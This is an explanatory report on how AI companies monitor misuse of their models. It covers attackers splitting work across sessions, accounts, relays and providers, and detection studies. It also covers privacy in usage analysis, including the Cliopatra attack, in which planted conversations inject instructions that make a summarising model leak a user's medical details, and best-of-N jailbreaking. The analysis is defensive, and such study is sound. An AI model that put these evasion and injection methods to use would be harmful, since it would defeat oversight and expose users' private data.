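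Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos. This is encouraging, but the finding depends on monitoring that an unusually careful attacker would try to evade. Some attackers may also have been satisfied with Opus and Sonnet, which were enough for the campaigns in the report. At least one wanted a stronger model. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

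## Evasion across sessions, accounts and providers

An attacker can try to avoid detection by splitting a project across several conversations, accounts or AI companies, so that nobody who sees only one part can tell what the project is for. How well monitoring works against this depends on the unit of detection, which is the amount of activity a company judges together.

| Unit of detection | Evidence available | Evidence lost when the work continues elsewhere |
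|---|---|---|
| Message | The wording of one request or answer | What the user asked before, and what they did with the answer |
| Conversation | The order of the requests, and how one answer leads to the next question | Parts of the project that the user handled in other sessions |
| Account | Months of activity, with payment and login records | Anything the same person did through another account |
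| Linked group of accounts | Shared infrastructure, and related work under different names | Work done with another company's model |
| Whole industry | Whatever the companies hold and are willing to share | Work on a model that runs on the user's own computers |

A larger unit of analysis contains more evidence, but also more innocent activity that could look like a weapons project by chance. A student who asks about fermentation equipment in March and lung disease in June is probably working on two unrelated assignments.

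### Two projects split between sessions

In a case that Anthropic calls GTG-30006, an Iranian operator used Claude to build software for spying on people inside Iran, including a program that recorded what victims typed in the Telegram messaging app. The operator used free accounts registered to 16 organisations, each with a single user. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. But the operator also split the projects into web-development tasks that looked harmless on their own, and Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator spread these tasks over later, smaller sessions.

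The refusal rate covers only the requests that were easiest to recognise. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragmented work, so the size of the drop is unknown.

GTG-87001 was a group in northern Yemen with three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance and control software. Anthropic reports that its safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed its full intent.

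Anthropic found the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons development and banned the accounts. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to help work out why.

The Yemeni group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. An ordinary software team might divide its work the same way, so the division is not suspicious in itself, and a detector has to recognise what the tasks accomplish together.

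### How relays separate accounts from people

Monitoring by account works best when each account belongs to one person. Reseller relays break that link in both directions.

One account can serve many customers, as the relay in the orthopoxvirus case did. This can hide a dangerous customer among ordinary ones. It can also make unrelated requests from several customers look like one dangerous project.

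One customer can also use many accounts. If a relay spread one person's 40 requests evenly over 20 accounts, each account would hold two of them, mixed in with other customers' messages. A rule that requires several flags on the same account would rarely select any of the 20.

Some relays use far too many accounts for investigators to examine one by one. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of passing almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 56 requests per account. The customers thought Kimi was answering them, so they did not know they were hidden from Anthropic.

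In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. The activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners, so checking the account holders' identities would not have exposed the hacktivist.

Anthropic tries to trace relay accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each one separately. Individual bans achieve little if the operator has spare accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account traced to one organisation can still carry another's requests.

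Relays can also give an AI company evidence it would not otherwise have. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded camera surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic saw the request only because Moonshot had passed it on.

### Remembering earlier sessions

Even within one conversation, a monitor has to recognise a harmful project from requests that each look harmless on their own. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitoring set-ups on simulated work by AI agents. The material included 582 conversations in which a user split a harmful task into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless counterparts.

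Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful conversations from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95. This means they would score a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one about 95% of the time.

The monitors were much worse at recognising when the harm began. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely only if it came after the agent's first harmful step and before the user's goal was completed, typically a span of about ten messages, and every monitor did poorly on this measure. Poor timing matters more for a data theft that is over in minutes than for a biological project that takes months. The benchmark also allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, far more than a large service could review.

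*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested a way to detect misuse that one user spreads across separate sessions. Specialists list the components a harmful project requires. A model then reads the AI system's answers in each session and records which components they contain. The method combines these records and flags the user once they have obtained a large enough share of the listed components. It ignores the user's stated purpose because users can lie about it.

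Suppose a project needs five components, A to E, and the company flags anyone who has obtained four. If a user gets A and B in one session, B and D in the next, and E in a third, the combined record is A, B, D and E. Magnet flags the user even though no session contained more than two components. Unrelated conversations and repeated requests for B don't change the record.

In a test of 336 cases, a detector that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet, which pools sessions, found 75.0%. Isak and Dressman do not report false positive rates, but if half of the cases were harmless, their other figures imply that the first detector wrongly flagged about three of 168 (1.8%) and Magnet about six (3.6%). The difference of three cases is too small to show how much pooling sessions increases false alarms. Both rates would be far too high for a real service, where attackers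 are very rare.

The test covered only phishing and a simple incendiary weapon. Applying Magnet to biology would be harder because it never removes a component from a user's record, so a virologist who used the service for five years might accumulate most of the components on a list through ordinary work. Removing components after a set time would help, but it would also let a patient attacker clear their record by waiting.

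Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet can find only the kinds of attack that specialists have described in advance. They also assume that the attacker uses only one account. On a relay, Magnet would combine components obtained by unrelated customers. Any system that remembers earlier sessions also requires the company to keep something from each one, which zero data retention may prevent.

### Comparing activity across accounts

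Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that compares different users' activity while the model is in use. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts, much as Clio does, and keeps the most suspicious examples from each group. When a group has enough of these examples, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This last step is slow, but about 99% of requests never reach it.

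The researchers divided each hacking task among several accounts and hid the tasks in simulated traffic from harmless users. The table compares their results with those for Magnet.

| Test | What the detector judged together | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman | One session | 44.6% | About 1.8% (implied) |
| Isak and Dressman | All of one user's sessions | 75.0% | About 3.6% (implied) |
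| Brown and colleagues, 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| Brown and colleagues, same traffic | Similar activity across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| Brown and colleagues, 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| Brown and colleagues, same traffic | Similar activity across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

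The two studies used different attacks and counted different things, so the rows are comparable only within each study. In both studies, the detector found more attacks when it analyzed more activity together.

At a more sensitive setting, Brown and colleagues' monitor, which compares accounts, reached 85.0% recall in the traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. It wrongly blocked 4.30% of harmless conversations, about half the 9.01% that the ordinary monitor blocked at the same recall.

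However, about 1% of the conversations in that test were harmful, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million base rate used earlier as an illustration. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. They also counted an attack as detected if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, but by then the attacker might already have most of the answers.

Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that it sometimes put parts of the same project into different groups, so the researchers changed it to compare each request with several related groups. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same jailbreak across accounts.

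This approach works when the parts of a project resemble one another, as the hacking subtasks did because they served the same attack. The questions in a biological project might be too varied for this, and the most similar requests in each group would probably come from legitimate scientists. Brown and colleagues tested only cyber tasks, so their results do not show how well the monitor would work on biological projects.

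Payment and network records can link accounts even when their requests have little in common. They are less useful for telling a relay's customers apart, because the payment details and internet connection may belong to the relay.

### Sharing evidence between companies

None of these studies tested a project that someone had split across different AI companies' models, but this happens in practice. The Chinese studio behind a fraudulent network of more than 20 dating apps used Claude to hold conversations as over 4,700 invented people. It used another provider's model to suggest replies for paid workers and an image-editing model to create profile pictures. According to Anthropic, the deception was not visible in any single exchange, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app. Anthropic shared details with the other providers so they could act too.

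That kind of sharing helps only after one company has enough evidence to understand the scheme. In the example with components A to E, the user could get A and B from one company and D and E from another. Neither company would then see all four components that would lead to a flag, so neither would have a case to share.

To find this user, the companies would have to exchange weak signals about people they have little reason to suspect, nearly all of whom would be innocent. They would also need a reliable way to recognise the same person on both services. Sharing a description of a known group or a new jailbreak is much easier because it need not include ordinary customers' details, but it would not reveal someone no company had noticed.

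### Does evasion weaken the attacker or hide them?

Evasion takes effort and may leave an attacker with a weaker model, which is reason for some optimism. More worryingly, monitoring may mainly find careless people and miss the most capable attackers.

There is good evidence that safeguards drive some users to other models. Anthropic reports that staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up after its safeguards degraded their attempts. They moved to Opus 4.6 expressly because they thought its safeguards were weaker. This is stronger evidence than the influenza case, where Anthropic inferred the researcher's motive from their choice of models.

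But Zhipu's staff also moved to another US company's leading model. Strong safeguards at one company can therefore push people towards a less protected model that may be nearly as capable. The platform in the chikungunya case similarly sent prompts that Claude would refuse to more permissive models. An attacker only has to get past the safeguards on the least protected of the strong models, so one company's safeguards achieve much less if its competitors lack similar ones.

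Dividing a project also requires knowledge, because someone has to decide what the parts are, make each one look harmless and combine the answers. A novice would find this difficult for a biological weapon, and a model that has never seen the whole plan is less able to correct mistakes in it. AI agents may make this easier for cyberattacks. Anthropic found that a lead agent in the GTG-10007 campaign divided the work and assigned it to other agents.

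Part of the worry about unseen attackers is that published cases can make attackers look much more careless than they are. Suppose 90 careless people and ten careful ones misuse a service, and the company detects 90% of the careless people and 20% of the careful ones. It will find 81 careless people and two careful ones. Careful people would make up 10% of all the attackers, but only about 2% of those the company found and nearly half of the 17 it missed.

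However, someone can be very good at surveillance or rocket design and still be bad at hiding from an AI company. State-linked groups appear throughout Anthropic's report, and some gave themselves away. In a surveillance case that Anthropic linked to Chinese intelligence, one user disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

An attacker who splits work across sessions, accounts and providers may get less help from the model and also be harder to find. The most dangerous attacker is a careful expert who needs only a few answers from a strong model. Splitting up a handful of questions takes little effort, and a detector that relies on accumulated evidence may never have enough. A novice who needs months of help is much worse off, because every attempt to hide makes the model's help harder to use.

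### Models that no provider can monitor

An attacker can avoid monitoring altogether by running an open-weight model, one that its developer has published for others to download, on their own computer. No AI company then has any messages, accounts or login records to examine. If a company hosts the model for customers, it can still monitor them.

Some users that Anthropic banned had combined Claude with tools outside Anthropic's control. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the design but did not stop the platform. A researcher in China who was building software for suppressing air defences also connected it to a model on an internal network. The Yemeni group had an offline simulation toolkit, so it could continue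 some of its work without Claude.

In each case, Anthropic could detect the part of the project that used Claude. As open-weight models improve, attackers will need monitored models for fewer tasks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a company's safeguards may eventually become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without them.

Anthropic argues that rival companies are speeding this up by training their models on Claude's answers. Its research found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to it. If a developer then published the model, anyone could run it unmonitored. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing rivals from copying Claude, and its report gives no figures for how large this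 effect is.

For now, the limits of monitoring depend on the task. If only a monitored model can solve a problem, an attacker who needs the solution has to risk detection. Once an open-weight model can solve it too, better monitoring by AI companies will not help, and any detection would have to come from elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum considers measures outside the AI industry, such as physical controls and supply-chain security, especially important in that situation.

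## Privacy in large-scale usage analysis

Tracking users across sessions and accounts helps a company find more misuse, but it also gives the company a more detailed record of each user, and nearly all users are innocent. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and families. How far monitoring intrudes on users' privacy depends on what machines process, what employees can read, and what published results reveal.

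A company can process a lot of user data while exposing very little of it, for example by running a classifier that scans every message but shows nobody the harmless ones. A study of 1,000 conversations processes far less data, but it could expose someone's medical history if the published results are too specific.

Anthropic uses Clio for both research and safety work, with different rules for each.

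| | Research runs | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
| What machines process | Full conversations, usually a random sample | Full conversations, including some from developers' own software |
| What employees can read | Descriptions of large groups | For a few authorised staff, groups of any size and the conversations in them |
| What outsiders can see | Descriptions and percentages that Anthropic releases | Cases that Anthropic chooses to publish |

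### Clio's four privacy layers

For research, Anthropic counts information as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Four layers should keep this information out of the results:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
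3. The model that names and describes each group has similar instructions to leave out private details.
4. Another model reads the finished descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information.

Suppose a user asks for help writing to their employer about a rare illness. The summary of that conversation should omit the employer's name, and the group of similar conversations should appear only if enough other people have made similar requests. If the name still reaches the group's description, the final audit should remove the group.

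Three of the four layers depend on a language model following its instructions. Anthropic accepts that any one layer can fail and relies on the others to compensate, but warns that failures at different stages may be correlated.

Anthropic tested the privacy layers on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor scored the text at each stage from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Anthropic considered 3 or above acceptable. About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, and the first layer reduced that share to about 1.5%. Nearly all the group descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4. Anthropic also tested the auditor on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, and it was right 98% of the time.

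These results are good, but they are weaker evidence than 5,000 separate tests would be, because the last stage produces one description for each group of conversations. If the groups averaged 100 conversations, as in Anthropic's cost estimate for Clio, there would have been only about 50 descriptions. Finding no failures among 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The test also used ordinary conversations, in which users were not trying to extract anyone else's information.

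### Different promises for research and safety

Safety runs keep small groups and skip the final audit, which would remove details that could identify a user. Authorised staff can trace the results to accounts, so limits on access are the main protection for users.

Safety runs can also cover more people. Anthropic's 2024 research results covered only users of Claude's free and Pro versions, while its safety runs also included some traffic from developers who connect their own software to the model. Anthropic excluded certain customers from both, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

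In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises that research runs give employees no access to raw conversations and never analyse a specific individual's behaviour. For safety runs, it promises strict limits on which employees can see results that can be traced to an account. Anthropic discloses this difference, but a user who has heard only that Clio is "privacy-preserving" could easily assume that the stronger research promise also covers safety runs.

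The test on 5,000 conversations concerned the research version, so it is not evidence of how well Anthropic protects people whose conversations appear in safety runs. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many employees have access, how often they open conversations and who checks their reasons.

### The Cliopatra attack

In *CLIOPATRA*, published in March 2026, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz showed that an attacker could get private information past Clio's research safeguards. They built their own copy of Clio from Anthropic's published description and attacked invented users, so they did not expose any real person's data.

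The attacker wants to find out which disease a particular person discussed with the chatbot. The study assumes that the attacker already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker can also try out the models that Clio uses and knows the minimum group size, which the researchers set at 50. The attacker must also see Clio's results, either because the company publishes them or because an employee passes them on.

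The attacker uses fake accounts to submit many conversations that resemble what the target probably wrote. If Clio groups them with the target's conversation, the group can reach the minimum size even though only one real person's conversation is in it. The planted conversations also contain instructions that lead Clio's models to include the target's medical details in the group's description. In *Research highlight*, the privacy blogger Ted notes that researchers have known for decades that minimum group sizes are vulnerable to attackers who add their own records.

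The researchers generated 100 medical conversations and added them one at a time to 1,000 real chats from WildChat. When the copy of Clio used Claude models, the attacker identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an AI model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone.

The 39% includes some lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever Clio's output revealed nothing useful. If those guesses were also right 22% of the time, the output revealed the disease in about 22 of the 100 cases. Whenever the attacker found a disease in the output, it was the correct one, so a real attacker could tell which answers to trust.

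The results varied with the model, the attacker's knowledge and the number of chats:

| Models used in the copy of Clio | Symptoms known | Real chats | Attack success | Guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 1,000 | 39% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 | 5 | 1,000 | 93% | 50% |
| Claude | 5 | 1,000 | 63% | 50% |
| Claude | 5 | 10,000 | 54% | 50% |
| Claude | 5 | 100,000 | 52% | 50% |

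The tests with five symptoms used a simpler way of extracting the disease and a faster version of the copy, so they are not directly comparable with the tests with one symptom.

The attack weakened as the number of chats grew because the planted conversations were less likely to end up in the target's group. With 100,000 chats, the output still revealed the disease in two cases. The researchers argue that even a few such leaks are a serious breach, because privacy protections should hold for the people most at risk, not just on average. That is a fair standard for a system that claims to reveal nothing private. But Anthropic's published analyses have often covered hundreds of thousands of conversations or more, so the 39% figure probably greatly overstates the risk to a typical user. Random sampling would also help, since if Clio sampled one conversation in ten, the target's would be missing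 from nine runs out of ten.

When the researchers separately tested the final audit on 205 group descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, the auditing model rejected none of them and gave more than half the top privacy score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or locations and that age and gender were common information. Those reasons are sensible for judging whether a stranger could identify the patient, but the attacker already knew who the patient was and wanted to learn about their health. Anthropic's privacy scale does not measure that kind of leak.

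The researchers reported the problem to Clio's developers before publication. According to *CLIOPATRA*, the developers commented on how realistic the assumptions were, but acknowledged the overall risk from this class of attack. They were exploring better filters for conversation summaries and group descriptions, as well as tighter limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubted that these measures would be enough, because a version of the attack that usually kept age and gender out of the description had worked about as well.

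Ted, who advises companies on privacy, thinks Clio may not need stronger mathematical protection in practice, because Anthropic samples conversations, probably has reasonable security and does not share the data publicly. He objects that Anthropic's privacy analysis did not rely on these factors and presented the design itself as safe. His objection matters more now that Anthropic has let outside research teams design their own Clio studies, because restricting access protects less when more people see the results.

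The attack matters less for safety runs, where authorised staff can already read the conversations. However, it works because text in a conversation can influence the model that summarises it, and safety runs may share that weakness. Someone might use it to make their own conversation look harmless, though *CLIOPATRA* did not test that.

### Differential privacy and Google's Urania

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an analysis publishes. Let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. An analysis *M*, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

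Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.1, so the results look almost the same with or without the record. If ε is 1, the multiplier is about 2.7.

Analysts usually meet this limit by adding random noise. One conversation can change a count of conversations about mpox by at most one, so noise of roughly that size can hide its presence. The company might publish a true count of 2,000 as 1,999 or 2,002, which makes no practical difference.

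Two properties make it easier to build larger systems from private analyses. Further processing of a private result can't weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the original data again. When a company runs several private analyses on the same data, it can add up their ε values to get an upper limit on the total privacy loss.

Anthropic decided that differential privacy would be difficult to apply to Clio because the results are detailed text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, a paper from Google Research, found a way to do it by restricting what the text can contain:

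1. Urania summarises each conversation and converts the summary into a list of numbers, much as Clio does.
2. It groups the conversations with a noisy version of k-means, so that no single conversation has much influence on where the centres are.
3. It adds noise to the size of each group and discards groups that then appear too small.
4. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword totals and keeps the most common ones.
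5. A language model writes a description of each group from those keywords alone.

The model in Urania's final step never receives a conversation, so instructions an attacker planted in one cannot reach it. The keyword list could reveal private information, so Urania either builds it with differential privacy or takes the words from public data.

This protection made the results much less useful. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics from a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's results.

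| Privacy setting | ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to about 300 at the high one. Even the high setting is not especially strict, because its total ε is 5, including 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list. This allows one conversation to make a result up to about 148 times more likely.

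The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on its keyword list. A description that vague would be of little use to an analyst looking for biological misuse.

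Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, emphasise that AI evaluators preferred Urania's descriptions up to 70% of the time. This is not very reassuring, because Urania and the system it was compared with both averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when an AI evaluator scored them separately. Liu and colleagues suggest that human readers might be better at noticing the lost detail.

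Google's own privacy test is also fairly weak evidence. The test measured how well one could detect whether a dataset contained one sensitive conversation, with 0.5 meaning random guessing. The score was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the non-private system. With only 200 runs, a difference that small could easily be chance.

The Cliopatra attack was a harder test of Urania. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it succeeded 63% of the time against the copy of Clio but only 47% against Urania with ε set at 25, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. With ε at 50, it succeeded against Urania 53% of the time with Claude models and 83% with Qwen. Kairouz is an author of both papers, so this test was not fully independent.

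The result at ε = 25 is encouraging but odd, because the formal guarantee at that setting is very weak. It allows one conversation to make an output up to about 72 billion times more likely. Urania's protection against this attack probably came more from its restricted keywords and the noise it happened to add than from the guarantee, so a more sophisticated attack might be more effective.

The guarantee proved in the original Urania paper also covers only a single conversation, although Knop and Liu describe ε as a limit on the influence of "any single user's contributions". If someone has 40 conversations in the data, the limit for all of them together is 40 times ε. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

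### Why the guarantee hides a dangerous user

Differential privacy conflicts with finding one dangerous person. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, and a single conversation shows that one user is trying to build a weapon. The company wants an analysis that names this user's account. Without that conversation, the analysis would have no evidence against the account and might name it by chance once in 100,000 runs. Differential privacy limits how much the conversation can raise that probability.

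| ε | Highest possible chance of naming the dangerous user's account |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0011% |
| 1 | 0.0027% |
| 5 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 12 | Almost no limit |

These figures ignore δ, which would add 0.001 percentage points if it were 1 in 100,000. They apply to any method, even one with a perfect classifier, because the limit is on the result, however the company produces it.

The company could choose an ε of 12, but the looser limit would apply to everyone. Differential privacy gives a patient with a rare disease and a weapons developer the same protection, because the guarantee doesn't depend on what a record contains or why someone wants to find it.

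A private analysis can still report patterns that involve many people. If 5,000 accounts copy the same jailbreak, removing any one of them hardly changes the result. Privacy therefore conflicts most with detecting the rare, individual cases that matter most for catastrophic misuse.

*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) describes finding unusual records and protecting privacy as "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and proposes publishing statistics about the unusual records instead of identifying them. An AI company could use this approach to publish a weekly count of conversations flagged for weapons content.

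With an ε of 1 for each week's count, the noise would typically be between one and two conversations. The company would easily notice a rise from 10 flags to 30, but not one from zero to one. Protecting all the conversations of a user with up to 40 flagged a week, rather than a single conversation, would require 40 times as much noise, which would also hide the rise from 10 to 30.

Newer systems have not removed the conflict. *SHIP* (2026), another differentially private system for analysing usage, is explicitly intended for aggregate analysis and not for identifying individual users.

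### Separating research from investigations

Some researchers have tried to give people different levels of privacy within one system. *DPOAD* (2022) describes a method for organisations that want outside analysts to look for anomalies in their data. The method gradually reduces privacy for records that look abnormal while preserving it for normal ones, which makes analysis of the abnormal records much more accurate.

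Giving unusual records less privacy could work for faulty sensors, but it would be unfair on an AI service. Virologists, people with rare diseases and speakers of uncommon languages have unusual conversations, so they would lose some privacy without having done anything suspicious. The method would also still protect the privacy of a weapons developer whose questions looked like ordinary coursework.

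*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015) is a closer match. It divides a population into protected people and a targeted group. Its search methods give protected people a formal privacy guarantee but can still identify members of the targeted group. They measure how closely someone is connected to others, for example by counting the short paths between them in a network. In experiments on real social network data, the private searches found almost as many targets as ordinary ones.

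An AI company could apply the same idea to accounts that share payment cards or internet connections, though it would miss a person with one ordinary account. It would also have to decide who belongs in the targeted group. That decision is manageable for people who evade a ban but much harder for scientists doing dual-use research.

**Keeping research and investigations separate** is simpler. The company would use differential privacy for research and publish only those results. It would investigate individuals through another process that starts from a specific reason, such as a classifier flag or an outside tip. If the published statistics showed a sudden rise in flagged questions about a toxin, the safety team could run its own search but could not use the research system to find out who had asked.

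Anthropic's arrangement already resembles this, although its research runs rely on the four layers rather than a mathematical guarantee. The separation lets the company make a strong promise about research without giving up investigations. But differential privacy limits only what the published results reveal, so people whose conversations are opened by a reviewer are protected only by the rules for that review.

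Those rules could require a reviewer to record a reason before opening an account, and to read the flagged exchange before anything else. The system could keep a log that reviewers cannot edit, and people outside the investigations team could check a sample of it. The company could then publish how many accounts its staff opened and how many of those reviews led to a ban, adding noise if the numbers were small.

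Anthropic says that it regularly audits Clio's privacy protections, but an independent audit would be more convincing. However, to judge whether an employee had a good reason to read users' conversations, an outside auditor might have to read some of them too, which would expose them to one more person. Checking a small random sample would expose fewer conversations, but it could miss an employee who had abused their access only once or twice.

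Better detection would also protect privacy. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, a good automated second check would keep about 9,900 harmless conversations away from human reviewers, although automated systems would still process just as much data.

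## Data retention, identity checks and reports to authorities

A reviewer can only judge what the company has kept. To assess the flagged grant application about a virus, they would need the user's earlier conversations, a way to tell that the same person wrote them all, and information about the laboratory named in the application. The company also needs a legal right to store the conversations, read them and pass them on.

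**Stored history** matters because each part of an attack can look innocent on its own. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask any of these questions, but together they are more worrying.

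**A stable identity** lets investigators connect those conversations to one person. An account often doesn't identify one person, because a business that builds an app on an AI model may send thousands of its customers' questions through a single account. When OpenAI agrees not to keep a business's data, it makes the business responsible for its users' behaviour. Criminals also steal business accounts, which Anthropic finds hard to detect unless it can compare new activity with the owner's normal activity.

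Institutional context has to come from outside the conversation. For example, an employer can confirm that a scientist works there and that the project has funding and safety approval.

The lawful basis for monitoring comes mainly from contracts and privacy law. Before a project can use Claude Fable or Mythos on Google's cloud service, Google requires someone authorized to sign contracts for the customer to accept extra monitoring terms. Legal reporting duties also depend on the type of content. OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse material, but says it "may" tell the police about biological misuse.

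### How long companies keep conversations

The table shows the usual rules for models without special restrictions. The first two rows come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. An API is the interface that developers use to connect their own software to a model.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations | Can a customer avoid storage? |
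|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for individuals | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 | No |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 | Yes, by agreement |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs it to prevent harm | Yes, with approval |
| Google Cloud | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Up to 90 days | Yes, on request or under some contracts |

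Individuals who let Anthropic train models on their chats agree to much longer storage, up to five years in a form that does not identify them. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a single retention period of 55 days for prompts and answers from developers who use the Gemini API.

Thirty days is short compared with the months a biological weapons project might take. If someone spread 40 questions evenly over six months, a 30-day store would hold about seven of them at a time. The company may keep a flagged exchange for longer, but it might already have deleted the ordinary-looking questions that would explain it.

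Anthropic keeps classifier scores longer than conversations, which can make errors impossible to check. If a classifier wrongly flagged a scientist in 2026, the score could still be on record in 2031, when nobody could read the conversation to see the mistake. Anthropic does not say what it uses such old scores for.

### What zero data retention prevents

Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep requests or answers after processing them. Real-time classifiers can still run because they work while the model is answering. They can block a reply and alert the provider to the type of misuse they detected. OpenAI makes one exception to zero data retention, for images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

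A provider that does not retain conversations cannot do anything that requires rereading them, such as searching for a newly discovered jailbreak or having a human reviewer check whether a flag was correct. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluated each interaction individually.

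An attacker using best-of-N jailbreaking exploits this weakness by sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The real chance would probably be lower, since similar prompts tend to fail together. A provider that kept only classifier results could still notice hundreds of blocked requests from one account. It would have much more trouble detecting a project in which no single request looked bad enough to block.

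### New rules for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. The change affected businesses that had arranged zero retention, but not individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

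Google introduced similar terms for models it designates as "Advanced AI", a category that includes Fable and Mythos. It keeps logs of every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must let Google share this data with Anthropic. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* applies regardless of the customer's earlier choices.

Many businesses objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. Willing attributes this partly to European data protection law, which allows a company to hold personal data only if it has a lawful reason, and only for as long as necessary.

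Anthropic had expected the objections. In a risk report that August, it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", but warned that the policy could hurt its business if competitors did not follow. A week later, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to monitor its strongest models without keeping customers' data. By early September, Anthropic had announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and was letting eligible customers use Fable with no data retention until the system was ready.

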